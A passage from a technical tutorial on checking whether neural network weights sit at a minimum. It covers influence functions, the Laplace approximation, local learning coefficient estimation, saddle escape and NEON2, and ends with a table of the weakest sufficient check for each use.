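- the proximity gap, because damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights;
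- the non-convergence gap, because the current weights are not at a stationary point;
- the linearisation error, from replacing a curved response with a straight line;
- the solver error, from computing the inverse only approximately.

The first three were the largest in the neural networks they tested. The last two were small, which means that the estimates were accurate answers to a different question. Bae and colleagues call the quantity behind this question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights θ that minimise

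(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − εℓ(θ) + (τ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the current weights, ℓ is the loss of the removed example and ε is 1/N. Dᵢ, the Bregman divergence, is the loss of example i minus its first-order approximation around the network's current output. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the new output and the current one.

When ε = 0, every term is zero at θˢ and none can be negative, so θˢ is a strict minimum regardless of the original loss. For example, the two-weight network at w = a = √0.9 was not at a stationary point for target 1 or target 0.8, but the divergence is ½(wa − 0.9)² for both. Its gradient there is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0, and the penalty adds τ to each. In general, the Hessian of the new objective at θˢ is exactly G + τI. The part of the original Hessian that can be negative disappears because it is weighted by the prediction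 errors, which are zero in the new objective.

The next table gives the correlation between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Training on from the current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
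| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so correlations between about −0.45 and 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero. Most of the correlations with retraining fall in this range, while those with the PBRF are far outside it. The rank correlation with the PBRF was weaker, at 0.52 for LeNet.

Later work matched retraining more closely. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) computed the inverse of G + τI more accurately and reached a rank correlation of about 0.5 with retraining in many settings. Averaging over several trained networks often raised the correlation to 0.6. The score uses retraining on many random subsets of the data, whose effects are probably easier to separate from training randomness than the effect of one example. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong,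 2025) likewise found that better Hessian approximations consistently gave better influence scores.

Wang and colleagues also found that directions of low curvature are essential for good estimates, which is a reason to keep the damping small. With τ = 0.001, damping reduces the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.0001 to one eleventh of its undamped value. A few retraining runs are a more direct test than λ_min for someone who wants to predict the effect of retraining.

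### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the probability distribution over the weights, given the data, with a Gaussian centred on a minimum. Its covariance is (NH)⁻¹, so the standard deviation along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ is 1/√(Nλ). The Gaussian exists only if every eigenvalue is positive.

Researchers also use the approximation to score how well a model explains its data. The score includes ½ log det H, half the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that log det H is ill-defined for neural networks, because a single zero eigenvalue makes it infinite. Near-zero eigenvalues are almost as bad, because an error that turns 0.0001 into 0.00000001 changes the score by 4.6, and a network can have a million such eigenvalues. A saddle can also go unnoticed, because if the number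 of negative eigenvalues is even and none is zero, the determinant is positive and the software returns a plausible number.

The usual remedy is a prior that favours small weights. It has the same effect as a weight-decay penalty with some coefficient c, so the Gaussian exists if λ_min of the plain loss is above −c. Using G in place of H removes this condition. But with this prior, the standard deviation in a flat direction is 1/√(Nc), which is 0.2 for N = 50,000 and c = 0.0005. With a million flat directions, a typical draw from the Gaussian lies about 200 away from the minimum, whereas the whole weight vector of the small residual network from the CIFAR-10 section had a length of 24.5. A quadratic approximation is unlikely to hold over such a distance, even if all the eigenvalues are positive.

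*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls the approximation invalid for neural networks and avoids the Hessian. It samples weights near the trained ones and measures how the losses of different examples vary together across those samples. The samples are kept close by a pull towards the trained weights, which to leading order has the same effect as damping.

### The local learning coefficient

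Singular learning theory studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It measures a trained network's complexity by the local learning coefficient (LLC). Near a minimum, the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum's loss is roughly proportional to ε^k as ε shrinks, and the exponent k is the LLC. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, a quadratic direction contributes ½ to the LLC, a quartic one ¼ and a flat one nothing.

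The LLC is defined even at degenerate minima. At the point (1, 1) of the two-weight network, for example, it is ½, although λ_min is zero and log det H is infinite. But the definition requires the point to be a local minimum of the expected loss over the distribution the data come from, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) acknowledges that there is "no clear way to ascertain this in practice".

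To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues sample weights with a probability density proportional to

exp(−NβL(θ) − (p/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²),

where β is normally 1/ln N and p is the strength of a pull towards the trained weights θˢ. The sampler takes gradient steps with added noise. The estimate is Nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at θˢ. If θˢ is a minimum and the samples stay near it, this difference cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is a warning sign.

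A positive estimate is much weaker evidence. If the loss is quadratic with a gradient of zero at θˢ, and p is large enough to hold the sampler in place, the estimate is

½ Σ Nβλᵢ / (Nβλᵢ + p).

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) used Nβ = 30 and a pull of 300 for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. If the pull has the same definition as p, a direction with a curvature of −1 lowers the estimate by 0.06, and the sampler diverges only where the curvature is below −10. A gradient of norm 1 lying in flat directions lowers the estimate by (30 × 1)²/300 = 3. The paper's estimates are in the hundreds, so neither effect would make them negative.

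This calculation may also partly explain a puzzling result in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). With a strong enough pull, the LLC estimates there were stable throughout training, although the weights were typically not at a minimum. The paper does not settle why, but suggests that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current weights. That would resemble what Bae and colleagues found for influence functions.

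### What a negative estimate can mean

Lau and colleagues give two causes of negative estimates: either θˢ is not near a minimum, or the sampler has moved from a real minimum to a region of lower loss. The second happened in the small networks of *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), where smaller steps helped. Plotting the loss along the sampler's path can help distinguish the two. A loss that falls from the start suggests that θˢ was not a minimum, while one that rises, levels off and then suddenly drops suggests that the sampler left a minimum.

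Changing the settings until the estimate is positive can discard a correct warning. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) assumed a noise level of 1 and estimated an LLC of about 9.5 for networks trained to solve a heat equation, across all the batch sizes and learning rates tested. Barajas-Solano rejected a noise level of 0.01 because it often gave negative estimates. The noise level enters the loss as 1/(2σ²), so the smaller value multiplies the loss by 10,000 while the pull stays the same. By the formula above, the estimate then responds to far weaker negative curvature. The sampler also used 256 fixed points, whereas training drew new points at every step, so the final weights may not have been at a minimum of the loss on those 256.

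*Compressibility Measures Complexity* lists several serious problems with current practice, including gaps in the theory of the sampler, sensitivity to β and unrealistically low values for large networks, so it mainly compares checkpoints of a single model under the same settings. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures a related volume that does not require a minimum of the loss. It can replace the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a changed network's predictions are from the original ones. This divergence is never negative and is zero at the current weights, so those weights minimize it.

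### Moving on from a point that fails

If the gradient is too large for the intended method, the first remedy is to train for longer or lower the learning rate (see the section on the gradient norm). If λ_min is clearly negative, one can evaluate the loss along the eigenvector v (see the section on near-zero eigenvalues). One can then move the weights to the lowest point found and continue ordinary training from there. The gradient norm and λ_min then need measuring again, because other directions of negative curvature may remain.

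In the two-weight network with target 1, one step from the origin along v reaches the minimum at (1, 1). Gradient descent from (0.000001, 0.000001) with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 140 steps just to bring both weights to 0.5. If the lowest loss along v is barely below the current loss, the negative eigenvalue matters only for methods that require λ_min to be zero or positive.

### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles, eventually

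When an eigenvalue λ is negative, the factor 1 − ηλ from the section on the gradient norm is above 1, so each step of gradient descent increases any displacement from the saddle along its eigenvector. The run can converge to the saddle only along a path with no such displacement. In the two-weight network, the starting points that lead to the origin lie on the line a = −w, and a random starting point has zero probability of being exactly on it.

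In 2016, Jason Lee and colleagues proved more generally that gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle if its starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. The theorem assumes exact gradients, continuous second derivatives, curvature of at most ℓ in absolute value everywhere, and a fixed learning rate below 1/ℓ. Wu and colleagues cite this result among the evidence that strict saddles are mostly escapable.

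Real training breaks several of these assumptions. At the edge of stability, λ_max is about 2/η, twice the theorem's limit. ReLU networks have kinks, and SGD uses noisy gradients. The theorem also doesn't cover saddles whose λ_min is zero. On the function x³, for example, gradient descent from any starting point between 0 and 1/(3η) converges to x = 0, which is not a minimum.

Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the limit of an infinitely long run. Suppose λ_min is −0.001, the learning rate is 0.1, and the weights are displaced from the saddle by 0.000001 along the eigenvector. The displacement grows by 0.01% per step, so it takes about 115,000 steps to reach 0.1. A run that ends after 50,000 steps is effectively still at the saddle. The theorem therefore can't replace measuring λ_min at the final weights.

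The random push that Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues add to gradient descent, described in the first section, limits this wait by ensuring with high probability that the displacement is not extremely small. Escape can still be slow. In a network with a million weights, a push of length 0.01 typically has a component of 0.00001 along the eigenvector, and the same escape takes about 92,000 steps. If λ_max is 10, Lanczos would find the direction with about 380 Hessian-vector products, which take as long as 760 to 1,520 gradient evaluations, so measuring the direction and stepping along it is much faster here.

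### Finding negative curvature from gradients alone

*NEON2*, the method of Allen-Zhu and Li, looks for such a direction without Hessian-vector products. The version for random examples works as follows:

1. Start at θ₀ + ξ, where θ₀ are the weights being tested and ξ is a tiny random vector.
2. Draw an example i and update θ ← θ − η(∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇Lᵢ(θ₀)). Repeat.
3. If θ moves farther from θ₀ than a set limit, take the direction from θ₀ to a randomly chosen earlier position as the candidate.
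4. Estimate the curvature along the candidate on newly drawn examples, and accept it if the estimate is at most −3δ/4, where δ is the curvature tolerance.
5. If several attempts find nothing, report that λ_min is at least −δ.

Both gradients in step 2 use the same example, so their difference is close to that example's Hessian times θ − θ₀. Subtracting them cancels the leftover gradient at θ₀, and the displacement grows only along directions of negative curvature. The number of single-example gradients the search needs is proportional to 1/δ², up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Another version uses full gradients and Chebyshev polynomials. The number of full gradients it needs is proportional to 1/√δ, as with Lanczos.

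The guarantees assume that the gradient and the Hessian of each example's loss change at a limited rate, and the version for random examples also assumes that the gradient noise is bounded. The limit on the gradient's rate of change, L, matters in practice because the number of gradients needed grows with (L/δ)². L has to hold for the most extreme example, so it can be far larger than λ_max of the average loss.

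The size of ξ is a harder obstacle. In the proof, its length is (100n)^(−3C) times a factor that depends on the curvature limits, where n is the number of weights and C is a large constant. For a million weights and C of at least 1, (100n)^(−3C) is at most 10⁻²⁴. Adding a vector that small to weights of ordinary size leaves them unchanged, even in double precision. Anyone who runs the method on a large network therefore needs a larger ξ than the proof allows, and should confirm the direction on new data, as in step 4.

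### The weakest sufficient check for each use

| Intended use | Weakest sufficient check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to train for longer | A short trial at a lower learning rate that no longer reduces the loss noticeably | Continue training |
| Showing that the weights are not at a minimum | A gradient that is reliably nonzero, or one Rayleigh quotient that is negative by more than the error | Make no claim either way |
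| Finding influential or mislabelled examples with damped Gauss–Newton influence functions | A loss that is convex in the network's outputs, and positive damping; λ_min is irrelevant | Choose another attribution method |
| Predicting the effect of retraining | Agreement with a few actual retraining runs | Reduce the damping, or average over several networks |
| Influence functions with the exact Hessian | A gradient much smaller than ‖b‖/N, and λ_min above −τ | Train further, increase the damping or use Gauss–Newton |
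| Laplace approximation with the exact Hessian | A near-zero gradient of the penalised loss, λ_min of the plain loss above −c, and a nearly quadratic loss across the width of the Gaussian | Use sampling; Gauss–Newton repairs only the eigenvalues |
| Comparing the LLC of several checkpoints | The same settings throughout, and sampled losses that level off above the starting loss | Use smaller steps, and report any negative estimates |
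| Interpreting the LLC as an absolute number | A minimum of the expected loss, which no measurement can establish for a large network | Report comparisons only |
| Proving that a strict minimum is nearby | A gradient norm of at most ε and λ_min above √(3ρε), with a proven bound on ρ | State the gradient norm and a lower bound on λ_min instead |
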